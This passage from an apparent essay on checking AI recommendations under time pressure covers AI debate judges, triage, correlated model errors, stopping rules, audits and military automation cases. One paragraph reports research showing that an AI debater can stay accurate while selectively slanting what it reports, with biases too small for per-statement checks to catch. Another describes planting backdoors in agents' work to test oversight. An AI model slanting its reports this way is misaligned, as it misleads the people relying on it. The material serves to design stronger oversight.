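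The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. Wrong approvals fell by seven to ten percentage points, which accounted for most of the benefit. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to repeat what the critic had written instead of checking it.

A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. That would be very useful under a deadline if it also holds for human judges. It might not, because when the judges in Michael and colleagues' study got a debate wrong, a quarter of the time they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

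Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. These judges often knew the answer already, so debate could help them less than it could help people. When three copies of the same model had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because some judges gave up correct answers to reach agreement.

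An institution could therefore test a proposed AI judge before using it by measuring whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is easy for programming problems because running the code shows whether it works. Hospitals and armed forces would need past cases in which someone had established the truth.

### Can a debate fit into two minutes?

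The people in these experiments had no tight deadline. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a whole debate was at most about 600 words, or two and a half minutes of reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The debates about science-fiction stories were about 1,000 words, or roughly four minutes of reading, plus the time people spent writing. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people took about seven minutes per question.

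But the two systems can start arguing as soon as a recommendation exists, so the debate can be ready when the judge opens the case. Both of the 2026 experiments with human judges used debates that the software had written in advance.

A person with two minutes shouldn't have to read the whole exchange either. The most useful part is the disputed step and the evidence that would settle it. For the invented stroke patient whose medication list was 14 months old, an opposing AI could have written, "The list is old. Ask whether she has started a blood thinner." The doctor could have read that in a few seconds and wouldn't have had to think of the question. Asking the daughter and looking in the handbag would still have taken as long as before.

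A finished debate can't account for what the person deciding has just seen or heard. If the daughter mentions a recent fall, the arguments on the screen won't reflect it. The systems could respond to new information, but then the doctor has to wait for the reply and read it.

The accuracy such a judge needs depends on how often the system making the recommendations is right. A judge with 84% accuracy, whichever side is correct, would reject 84% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones, a ratio of about 5. This would improve on a system that is right 80% of the time, which requires a ratio above 4. A system that is right 95% of the time requires a ratio above 19, so following every verdict would lower its accuracy to 84%. Following the verdicts would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation were more than about 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

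It is usually better to treat the verdict as one piece of evidence. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge who is right 84% of the time rules against its recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is correct falls from 95% to about 78%. When accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a correct one, this calls for another check rather than a rejection. The same ruling from a judge who is right only 57.6% of the time would lower the chance from 95% to about 93%.

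### When both debaters read the same file

A debate between two AIs can expose a step that doesn't follow from the facts, but it can't be relied on to expose a false fact that both sides accept. Two systems working from the military's targeting database in February 2026 would both have seen the school in Minab listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They might have disagreed about which weapon to use or when to strike, but neither would have had much reason to question the label. A commander could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

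The theorem takes the starting facts as given, so it does not help here. Forty-three bits could be enough to confirm that a trillion-step calculation was carried out flawlessly, even if it began with an outdated database entry.

The obvious response is to give the opponent evidence that the first system did not use. At Minab, that could have been a recent satellite image or a list of local businesses. The opponent would look for anything that contradicted the file. The debate would then direct verification by giving the judge a specific contradiction to check.

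The experiments offer some support for this approach. Debate helped most clearly when the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier research, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also see the text. Debate may help mainly by giving people facts they lack, and much less by helping them reason about facts they already have.

Using two different models instead of two copies of one should also help, though perhaps only modestly, because separately written programs can share failures, as Littlewood and Strigini describe.

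### Disputes about values

Two sides can disagree without either making an error. Doctors who accept the same 15% risk of sepsis in a premature baby can still disagree about antibiotics, because they weigh the benefits and harms of treatment differently. If two AI systems argued those positions, each recommendation would follow from its own weighting, so cross-examination would find no error in either.

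The experiments provide little evidence about such cases. Carro and colleagues left out questions without a correct answer because they could not have measured whether debate improved people's judgement on them. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on ethical and political issues, and that a debater could persuade a judge to accept a framing that goes against the judge's interests.

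Debate might still save time by showing that the disagreement is only about values. If the systems agreed on the baby's test results, the doctor would not have to read two long arguments about them. The doctor and the parents would have to decide for themselves how much harm from unnecessary antibiotics is worth accepting to treat one real infection early, and that might take longer than two minutes.

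Even a debate about facts can influence a choice about values. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater can stay accurate enough to win while choosing what to report in order to pursue another aim. Small biases that would each pass a check can add up over many rounds. They propose looking for a consistent slant across several rounds instead of checking each statement on its own.

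For example, a debater might only have to establish whether an artery is blocked. It could do so correctly but choose details that make a transfer seem urgent and leave out the patient's frailty. The neurologist would then be right about the artery but have a distorted view of whether to transfer the patient.

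## What would a verification procedure with a deadline look like?

A procedure has to specify who checks what, in what order, and what happens if time runs out. Researchers have tested several possible steps separately, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence below.

Suppose security software at a hospital detects a possible intruder and recommends disconnecting the server that handles drug orders. A real intruder could start copying patient records in about ten minutes, but disconnecting the server over a false alarm would force nurses to order drugs on paper unnecessarily.

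| Step | In this case | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Set the time budget and default action | Decide by minute nine, or else block the server's outside connections | Proposed |
| Sort by stakes, reversibility and doubt | Send the case straight to a senior analyst | Tested in a large medical trial |
| Record a human judgement first | The analyst reads the raw log and writes down a view | Tested in experiments |
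| Check key facts against an outside source | Phone the engineers to ask about planned maintenance | Partly tested |
| Get a second, independent check | A colleague examines a different log at the same time | Tested, with mixed results |
| Decide, delay or take a reversible step | Disconnect, wait or block outside connections | Rule derived from a model |
| Log the reasons | Write one sentence and name the evidence | Proposed |
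| Audit afterwards | Re-examine a random sample of cases | Mostly proposed |

### The deadline and the default

Carrying out the decision takes up some of the available time. If disconnecting the server takes a minute, the analyst has nine minutes to decide. A colleague who needs three minutes for a second check must start by minute six. Working backwards like this shows which checks to start immediately, such as a phone call that someone may be slow to answer.

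The default action is what happens if the deadline passes before the check is finished. It matters most when a team is overloaded, because more cases run out of time. Patent examiners with fewer hours granted more weak patents, because the default under the law is to grant.

The default should depend on how often the system is wrong in cases that run out of time, which are probably harder than average. If a system is wrong 5% of the time overall but 15% of the time in those cases, refusing becomes the safer default once accepting a wrong recommendation is about six times as bad as rejecting a right one. Using the overall error rate would put that threshold at 19 times.

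A partial action is often better than full action or none. Blocking the server's outside connections stops most data theft but still lets nurses order drugs, and the analyst can undo it in seconds. The usual failure is a default that nobody deliberately chose, such as a screen that treats silence as approval because that was convenient for the programmer.

### Which cases get more time

Triage means checking cases more closely when an error is likely, serious or hard to undo. The best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read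 those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from sorting. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and nobody had to decide within minutes.

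Another way to sort cases is to let a system settle those where its confidence is high and hand over the rest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two AI judges. A cheap judge gave a verdict with a probability, and a slower, stronger judge took over when that probability was too low. On 1,610 comparisons, the cheap judge handed over 31%, and the pair was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the strong judge alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of questions, the cheap judge had to hand over 74% for the pair to match the strong judge.

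A person could take the place of the stronger judge, though this experiment did not test that. Handing over uncertain cases does not catch errors the first judge makes with high confidence. In the experiment, confidence predicted correctness less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. The confidence cut-off for handing over a case also has to suit local cases. Choosing it cautiously, with about 100 labelled examples, cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

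Cases without a flag still need some review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the checking of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review raised the number to 27. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flagged-case review alone and 25 with ordinary review added. Ordinary review made the results less dependent on the flags because it could find errors the AI had missed.

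A team can also learn where its checks matter as it works. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, developed a method that sends human checks to the questions where they improve an estimate most. It needed up to 22.7% fewer checks than dividing them equally among questions in simulated data, but at most 4.5% fewer in a real survey. The gain is small when all the questions are about equally hard. The method was designed to estimate averages, so these figures may not apply to catching individual mistakes.

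### Dividing up a shift

Six reviewers working a 12-hour shift have 4,320 minutes for review, ignoring breaks. They receive 600 recommendations, 24 of which are wrong. Suppose *t* minutes of review catch a share 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) of errors, the same kind of curve as in the queueing model. If the reviewers divide their time equally, each recommendation gets 7.2 minutes, and they catch 51% of the errors, or about 12.

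Now suppose software flags 60 cases as doubtful. The team could give each of those 40 minutes and each of the other 540 three minutes, for a total of 4,020 minutes. The longer review catches 98% of errors and the shorter one 26%, so the result depends on how many of the errors are in the flagged cases.

| Minutes per case (flagged, other) | Errors caught if flags hold half the errors | Errors caught if flags are no better than chance |
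|---|---|---|
| 7.2, 7.2 | 12 | 12 |
| 40, 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 26.5, 4.5 | 15.5 | 10 |

The 40-minute plan matches equal review only if the flagged items contain about 35% of the errors. Items flagged at random would contain 10%, so fairly good flags can still do worse than equal review.

The third plan takes the same 4,020 minutes as the second but does better whether the flags are good or useless. If the flagged cases contain half the errors, it leaves every case with about the same chance of a missed error, 1.4%. The plan follows a result from the mathematics of searching, which *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI output. Once a flagged case has had half an hour, another minute does more good on a case that has had only three minutes.

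Both plans leave 300 minutes per shift for random audits of unflagged cases, enough for ten audits of 30 minutes each. Under the 40-minute plan, 1,000 audits would find about 16 missed errors if the flags are good and about 28 if they are useless, but that many audits would take 100 shifts. The team can get an earlier hint from the flagged cases, where reviewers should find about 12 errors in a single shift if the flags are good and only two or three if they are useless.

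### A human judgement first

Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer protects a reviewer from anchoring, which grew stronger under a countdown in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. But people who commit to a view first tend to ignore good advice, as the trauma clinicians did.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement that avoids this. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The study simulated this with more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, including ones on diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. The arrangement beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

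Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time makes 1,000 recommendations, people are right 80% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. The first person disagrees with 180 of the 900 right recommendations and 80 of the 100 wrong ones, so a second person settles 260 cases. That person wrongly rejects 36 right recommendations and wrongly accepts 16 wrong ones. Another 20 wrong recommendations get through because the first person agreed with them. The total is 72 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone.

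With people this accurate, the arrangement stops outperforming the AI alone once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. It also needs extra staff, because a second person had to step in for about a fifth to a half of cases in Berger's datasets.

A more serious problem is that the new arrangement did worse when the AI was wrong. In the datasets, people who disagreed with wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time, whereas the second person in the arrangement rejected it only 47% of the time. The arrangement still did better overall because the AI was usually right.

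For a strike on a building, it may be better to act only if the person and the AI agree. In the example, this rule would let through 20 wrong recommendations instead of 36, but it would block 180 right ones instead of 36. The rule is better if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

People also find it hard to make an independent first judgement when they see only the cases the AI has flagged. Before opening the log, the hospital's analyst already knows that the software has flagged a possible intruder. Mixing in some unflagged cases would help, if there is time to review them.

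### The facts that matter

Most recommendations depend on a few factual assumptions that would change the decision if they were false. At the hospital, one of them is that no engineer is moving data for ordinary maintenance. The analyst can check this with a two-minute phone call, but not by spending longer rereading the alert.

When there isn't time to check every fact, a reviewer can rank them by the chance that each is false, times the harm if it is, divided by the minutes needed to check it. Suppose the chance of unannounced maintenance is 20% and the chance of a faulty clock in the log is 2%. If either would make the alarm false and each takes two minutes to check, phoning to ask about maintenance is worth ten times as much as checking the clock.

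Evidence from AI agents supports checking facts early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs and puts the typical first error less than a fifth of the way through. A problem was noticed in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Checking the agent's beliefs against the outside world was among the measures that could have addressed most of the failures. However, a language model made that judgement afterwards from the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the check in place.

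This step often fails because reviewers check whatever is easiest to look up. The outside source may also have copied the original record, so the two agree even when both are wrong.

### Why a second model is a weak second check

Two checks are independent if the chance that one is wrong doesn't depend on whether the other is wrong. Two AI models are rarely independent, because they learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconceptions. They may also be using the same outdated record.

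Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models share errors when judging which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4.

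Suppose two models are each wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, the second would also be wrong on 8% of the cases that the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong on 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%, of those cases. When the two models agree, the chance of an error is then about 5%, compared with 8% for one model alone. It would be under 1% if their errors were independent.

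Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The task was to say how one sentence relates to another, and the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

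The pattern is similar for legal questions, which have firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of more than 350 models, found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

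A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The second model may have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by it alone were not clearly worse than the mixed pair.

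Disagreement between models is therefore a reason to look closer, while their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a panel's "accept" decisions against sources when its members are likely to share errors. A weaker model with a new satellite image could be a better second check than a stronger one with the old file.

### Two people

Two people can also make the same error, particularly if the second hears the first one's answer. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) summarises an observational study in a children's hospital. Most nurses did the required double-checks, but rarely independently, and these checks made little difference to errors compared with a check by one nurse. When nurses double-checked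 without being required to, errors were rarer and less serious. Nurses may have chosen to double-check when they were already being careful, so the study cannot show that the voluntary checks prevented errors.

Other evidence suggests that double-checking has at most a small benefit. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications after double-checking and 2.98 after single-checking. It also notes that a medication-safety institute ranks checklists and double-checks fourth among seven ways to reduce errors.

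Two checkers can each assume the other is being careful, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed while working through a hiring example with two official overseers. Giving the checkers different jobs should help. At the hospital, the analyst examines the server log while a colleague who has not heard the analyst's view examines the network log. They can work at the same time, so the second check need not delay the decision.

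### When to stop

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Let *q* be the chance that the recommendation is still wrong after the checks so far, and *K* the harm of acting on it if it is. Let *r* be the share of remaining errors that another minute would reveal, and *D* the harm of waiting that minute, including the delay to other cases. The reviewer should stop when

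*r* × *q* × *K* < *D*.

In the queueing model, a similar threshold determined whether to start checking. Here the reviewer applies it again after each check, because a clean result lowers *q*.

Suppose software recommends a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke patient, the recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, and giving the drug wrongly is as bad as delaying correct treatment by 100 minutes. If *D* is 1, *K* is 100. Spending a minute reading the patient's notes reveals perhaps 10% of errors, so it prevents 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 units of harm, less than the 1 unit caused by the delay. Asking the family about blood thinners also takes a minute but might reveal half of all errors, which would prevent 2.5 units of harm, so the doctor should ask. If the answer is reassuring, *q* falls to 2.6% and reading the notes would prevent only 0.26 units, so the doctor should stop checking and treat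 the patient.

A strike on a fixed building can usually wait. Suppose there is again a 5% chance of error, but a wrong strike is as bad as delaying a correct one by 100 days, or 144,000 minutes. If a minute of review still reveals 10% of errors, the first minute is worth 720 minutes of delay. The analyst should keep checking for about 66 minutes, until the chance of an error falls to about 0.007%. Doubling the harm of a wrong strike would add only seven minutes, because review time grows with the logarithm of the stakes.

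In practice, an analyst rereading one file would stop learning anything long before that. *r* would drop to almost zero while *q* stayed high, and under the rule the analyst should stop rereading. The strike still would not be safe, so the analyst would need another source, or the commander should hold off.

Some checks reveal nothing until they are finished, so the reviewer has to weigh the benefit of the finished check against the full delay. If a new satellite image takes three hours and would expose 80% of errors, the commander should wait for it, because it prevents as much harm as a 5,760-minute delay would cause and takes only 180 minutes.

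The numbers in the rule will be guesses, and it is usually safer to overestimate a system's error rate than to underestimate it. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the rate tenfold can lose almost five times as much as one who overestimates it tenfold. Lijo also tested the effect on an AI reviewer checking financial briefs with nine figures each. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

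If the reviewer stops while still in doubt, a reversible step can allow more time, provided that someone can reverse it in practice. In the failed agent runs, restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 cases. Reconnecting a hospital server takes seconds, but it doesn't make up for a dose that a patient missed while the orders were on paper.

### Logs, audits and planted errors

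A useful log entry records the first judgement, the facts checked, the source used for each, the decision and the reason for it. It should also show when the recommendation arrived and whether the default took effect. The oversight template by Gaube and colleagues includes a record of the reasoning, but they have tried it only on paper examples. Reviewers can easily write reasons after making up their minds, so the log should timestamp the first judgement before the reviewer sees the AI's answer.

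*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests testing whether oversight is more than a formality by tracking the quality of overrides, how often cases go to someone more senior, near misses, and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. A low override rate alone is ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking its recommendations.

A manager can tell these apart by slipping in recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, they seem to be catching about 60% of errors. If they also found 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 50, of which they missed 20. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. With only 20 planted errors, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

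In a drug-safety simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically identified or avoided six of eight planted hazards, but only 55% noticed that a patient had a documented allergy to the drug. They typically performed one of the seven items on the double-check. Measuring only hazard detection or only completion of the double-check would have missed the other problem.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as backdoors in code, in the work of AI agents at AI companies. The test would measure the share of these flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the staff catch. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

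Planted errors need a safeguard that removes them before anyone acts on them. If they look artificial, reviewers will learn to spot them. Showing reviewers what they missed may be as useful as measuring how much they catch, since the programmers who saw their own results went on to catch far more hidden defects.

### Does it use up the time AI saved?

Checking an AI's work sometimes uses up time the AI appeared to save. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the original documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, which still saves 56. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, saving 28 more but leaving the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

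Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. The six reviewers spend 72 hours to catch about 15 errors, or nearly five hours per error. That would be far too long for a spelling mistake but well justified for a wrong drug dose.

The Swedish trial shows that a procedure can save time and still check carefully. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less screen-reading work and that the screening caught more cancers. The trial saved this work by dropping the second reading where it was least likely to help.

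A team can also check less once it has shown that its system rarely makes errors. In one of Lijo's examples, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to fix it and 600 to deal with it if nobody catches it. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of outputs are wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need about 350 audits in a row without an error to show that its error rate is below that threshold.

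### Will people learn to tick it through?

Many people will probably skip required checks when they are short of time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies and cites observations in which nurses carried out between about 50% and almost 100% of required double-checks. Nurses skipped them when they were busy, when no colleague was free or when the risk seemed low. Rushed checks became superficial, and junior nurses could be reluctant to question a senior colleague.

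A longer checklist would probably make this worse. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. In some studies, compliance improved with training and visual reminders, or with barcode systems that recorded each check, but the evidence is limited, and people can complete a check without paying attention.

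The form's design can make it harder to complete without checking. It could have fields for the date of the latest entry in the medication list and the name of the person who confirmed it, instead of a box marked "medication list checked". People can still copy a date without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs, so planted errors remain necessary.

Rejecting a recommendation should also take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. Requiring one sentence in both cases would remove that difference.

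## Which deadlines can be moved, and which decisions can be made in advance?

Institutions can often move a deadline that comes from an order, a habit or fear of a rival. The planners who put the Minab school on the first day's target list, for example, could have scheduled it for the second day. A doctor treating a stroke faces a fixed deadline, because the doctor cannot slow the damage to the brain to gain time for checking. When a deadline is fixed, people can do some of the deliberation beforehand by deciding when a machine may act.

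A simple way to tell the difference is to ask what more waiting would cost:

| Decision | Another minute | Another hour | Another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an incoming missile | Possibly the last chance | – | – |
| Treating a stroke | A little of the benefit | Much more of it | Often the chance to treat at all |
| Stopping an intruder who is copying records | Some records | Perhaps all of them | – |
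| Striking a fixed building, as planned | Nothing | Nothing | Usually little |

Whether a deadline can be moved can depend on an earlier choice. Once bombs were falling elsewhere, delaying the Minab strike might have lost some of the advantage of surprise. If delay becomes a disadvantage only after someone gives an order, they should check before giving it.

Deadlines set by habit are easier to test. Suppose a bank decides on every suspicious payment within ten minutes because it always has. Staff can check whether the bank lost anything in the cases that ran late.

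### How stock markets bought time

After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices fall too far. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), an order from the US markets regulator, describes how they work. Exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its level at the previous day's close. If it closed at 6,000, these would be the triggers:

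| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | The same |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

Regulators needed several attempts to find these thresholds. The first rule, in 1988, stopped trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then a 12% drop. Share prices rose so much that by 1996 a 250-point drop was only 4.5%. Regulators raised the trigger to 350 points, but in October 1997 a fall of 4.5% was enough to reach it. Trading stopped for half an hour, then prices dropped to the next trigger. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reported a concern that halting so early might spark panic selling.

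Regulators then switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10%. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the market fell 9% and rebounded without setting it off. The present thresholds date from 2012. Regulators also added limits for individual shares. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes these as price bands of 5% or 10% based on the previous five minutes.

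The market-wide halts have been used on only four days since then, all in March 2020. A study by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive because three of the four halts came around the start of trading, one of them a second after the market opened. That left no earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually settle after the opening anyway. The SEC did conclude that the halts appeared to do no harm.

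A halt could also make things worse if traders rush to sell before it starts. Evidence from China suggested that selling increased as prices approached a 7% limit. The exchanges' study found no such "magnet effect" in the US, but it relied on only four days, which is very little evidence. On one of those days, 16 March, the index fell 12.18% without being drawn down to the 13% threshold.

When a circuit breaker triggers, the exchange stops everyone at once, so no trader loses by pausing while a rival carries on. This advantage is hard to copy elsewhere.

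### More time for a nuclear decision

Nuclear planners work with a timeline of about 30 minutes from the warning of an attack. Launching US missiles takes at least five minutes, according to Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) in *Prove It Before You Use It*, which leaves at most 25 to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and make a decision. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The retired general Michael Hayden, quoted in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, said the system "is not designed to debate the decision".

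But this deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos, which cannot move out of the way. Submarines on patrol would survive, and bombers could take off. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for Congress, concludes that the pressure to launch within minutes would be high only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy US forces or the means of commanding them. After a limited nuclear strike in a regional war, the president might have hours or days.

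The US warning system gave false alarms in 1979, when someone loaded a test scenario into it, and in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced signs of a Soviet attack. Staff identified both errors before a president had to decide, much as Petrov did in the Soviet Union. Falcone and colleagues worry that machine learning could make such errors harder to catch. Real attacks are too rare to provide much training data, and a system that reports "no attack" every day will build up an excellent record whether or not it could recognise one.

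James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded the North American air defence headquarters, proposes a third option between launching and waiting, which he calls "decide under attack" (Winnefeld, 2019, *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*). The president would order a response that starts a few hours later and could cancel it before then.

| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
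|---|---|---|
| Launch now | The US retaliates | The US starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Do nothing yet | The US may be unable to respond if the president dies | Nothing happens |
| Order a delayed response | The US retaliates even if the president dies | The president cancels the order |

Under the proposal, the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it, so a false warning could still lead to war if the president gave the order and then lost the ability to cancel it. Winnefeld considers that combination extremely unlikely to occur by accident. An enemy could try to cause it by faking an attack and then jamming communications, but Falcone and colleagues point out that many channels would still work if no bombs had fallen.

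Other proposals would rule out a quick launch, for example by altering missiles to take longer to prepare. Chambers and colleagues reject this, arguing that an enemy who knew the silo missiles could not be launched in time might be more tempted to attack them, and that in a crisis both sides might race to make their missiles ready again. These objections are serious, but they have less force against Winnefeld's plan, which keeps the option of an immediate launch. They also rest on judgements about how an enemy would think, and Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

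Their own recommendations would gain time in less dramatic ways. The US could make its forces and communications harder to destroy, improve early warning, and rehearse with the advisers a president would call.

### Letting a machine fire

A circuit breaker halts trading under rules set in advance, and a mistaken halt delays traders by 15 minutes. Armed forces write similar rules for air-defence systems, where a mistake can kill people.

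The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist, has worked with the system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern.

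There is a strong case for automatic fire, because operators who had to approve every shot could not cope with a large missile attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success.

Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains what happened:

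1. As the Tornado descended, its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
2. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power fault that its crew could not see.
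3. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the operators also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
4. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died.

The operators had followed their rules. The British inquiry also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so some of the hurry may have come from habit.

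Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When radar interference created a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Hawley says the officer either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The safeguard failed because, in that mode, the software could fire as soon as the launchers were ready. One battery fired at once. Its missile found no target at the false track and homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead, killing one person.

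The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war, in which nine enemy missiles were mixed in with some 41,000 friendly flights. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. At that rate, the system would have had about a 60% chance of making no errors in a test with 10,000 friendly flights. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts much of the blame on an earlier problem, the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

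Better rules would have been narrower, and could have lapsed when their assumptions failed. For instance, they could have required a battery without its identification codes to switch to semi-automatic mode. That would also carry a risk, because a real anti-radiation missile might arrive while the operators hesitate. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively left them unable to fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to request approval.

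Human approval does not eliminate friendly fire either. Three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a piloted Kuwaiti jet was suspected of shooting them down.

### Cyber defence

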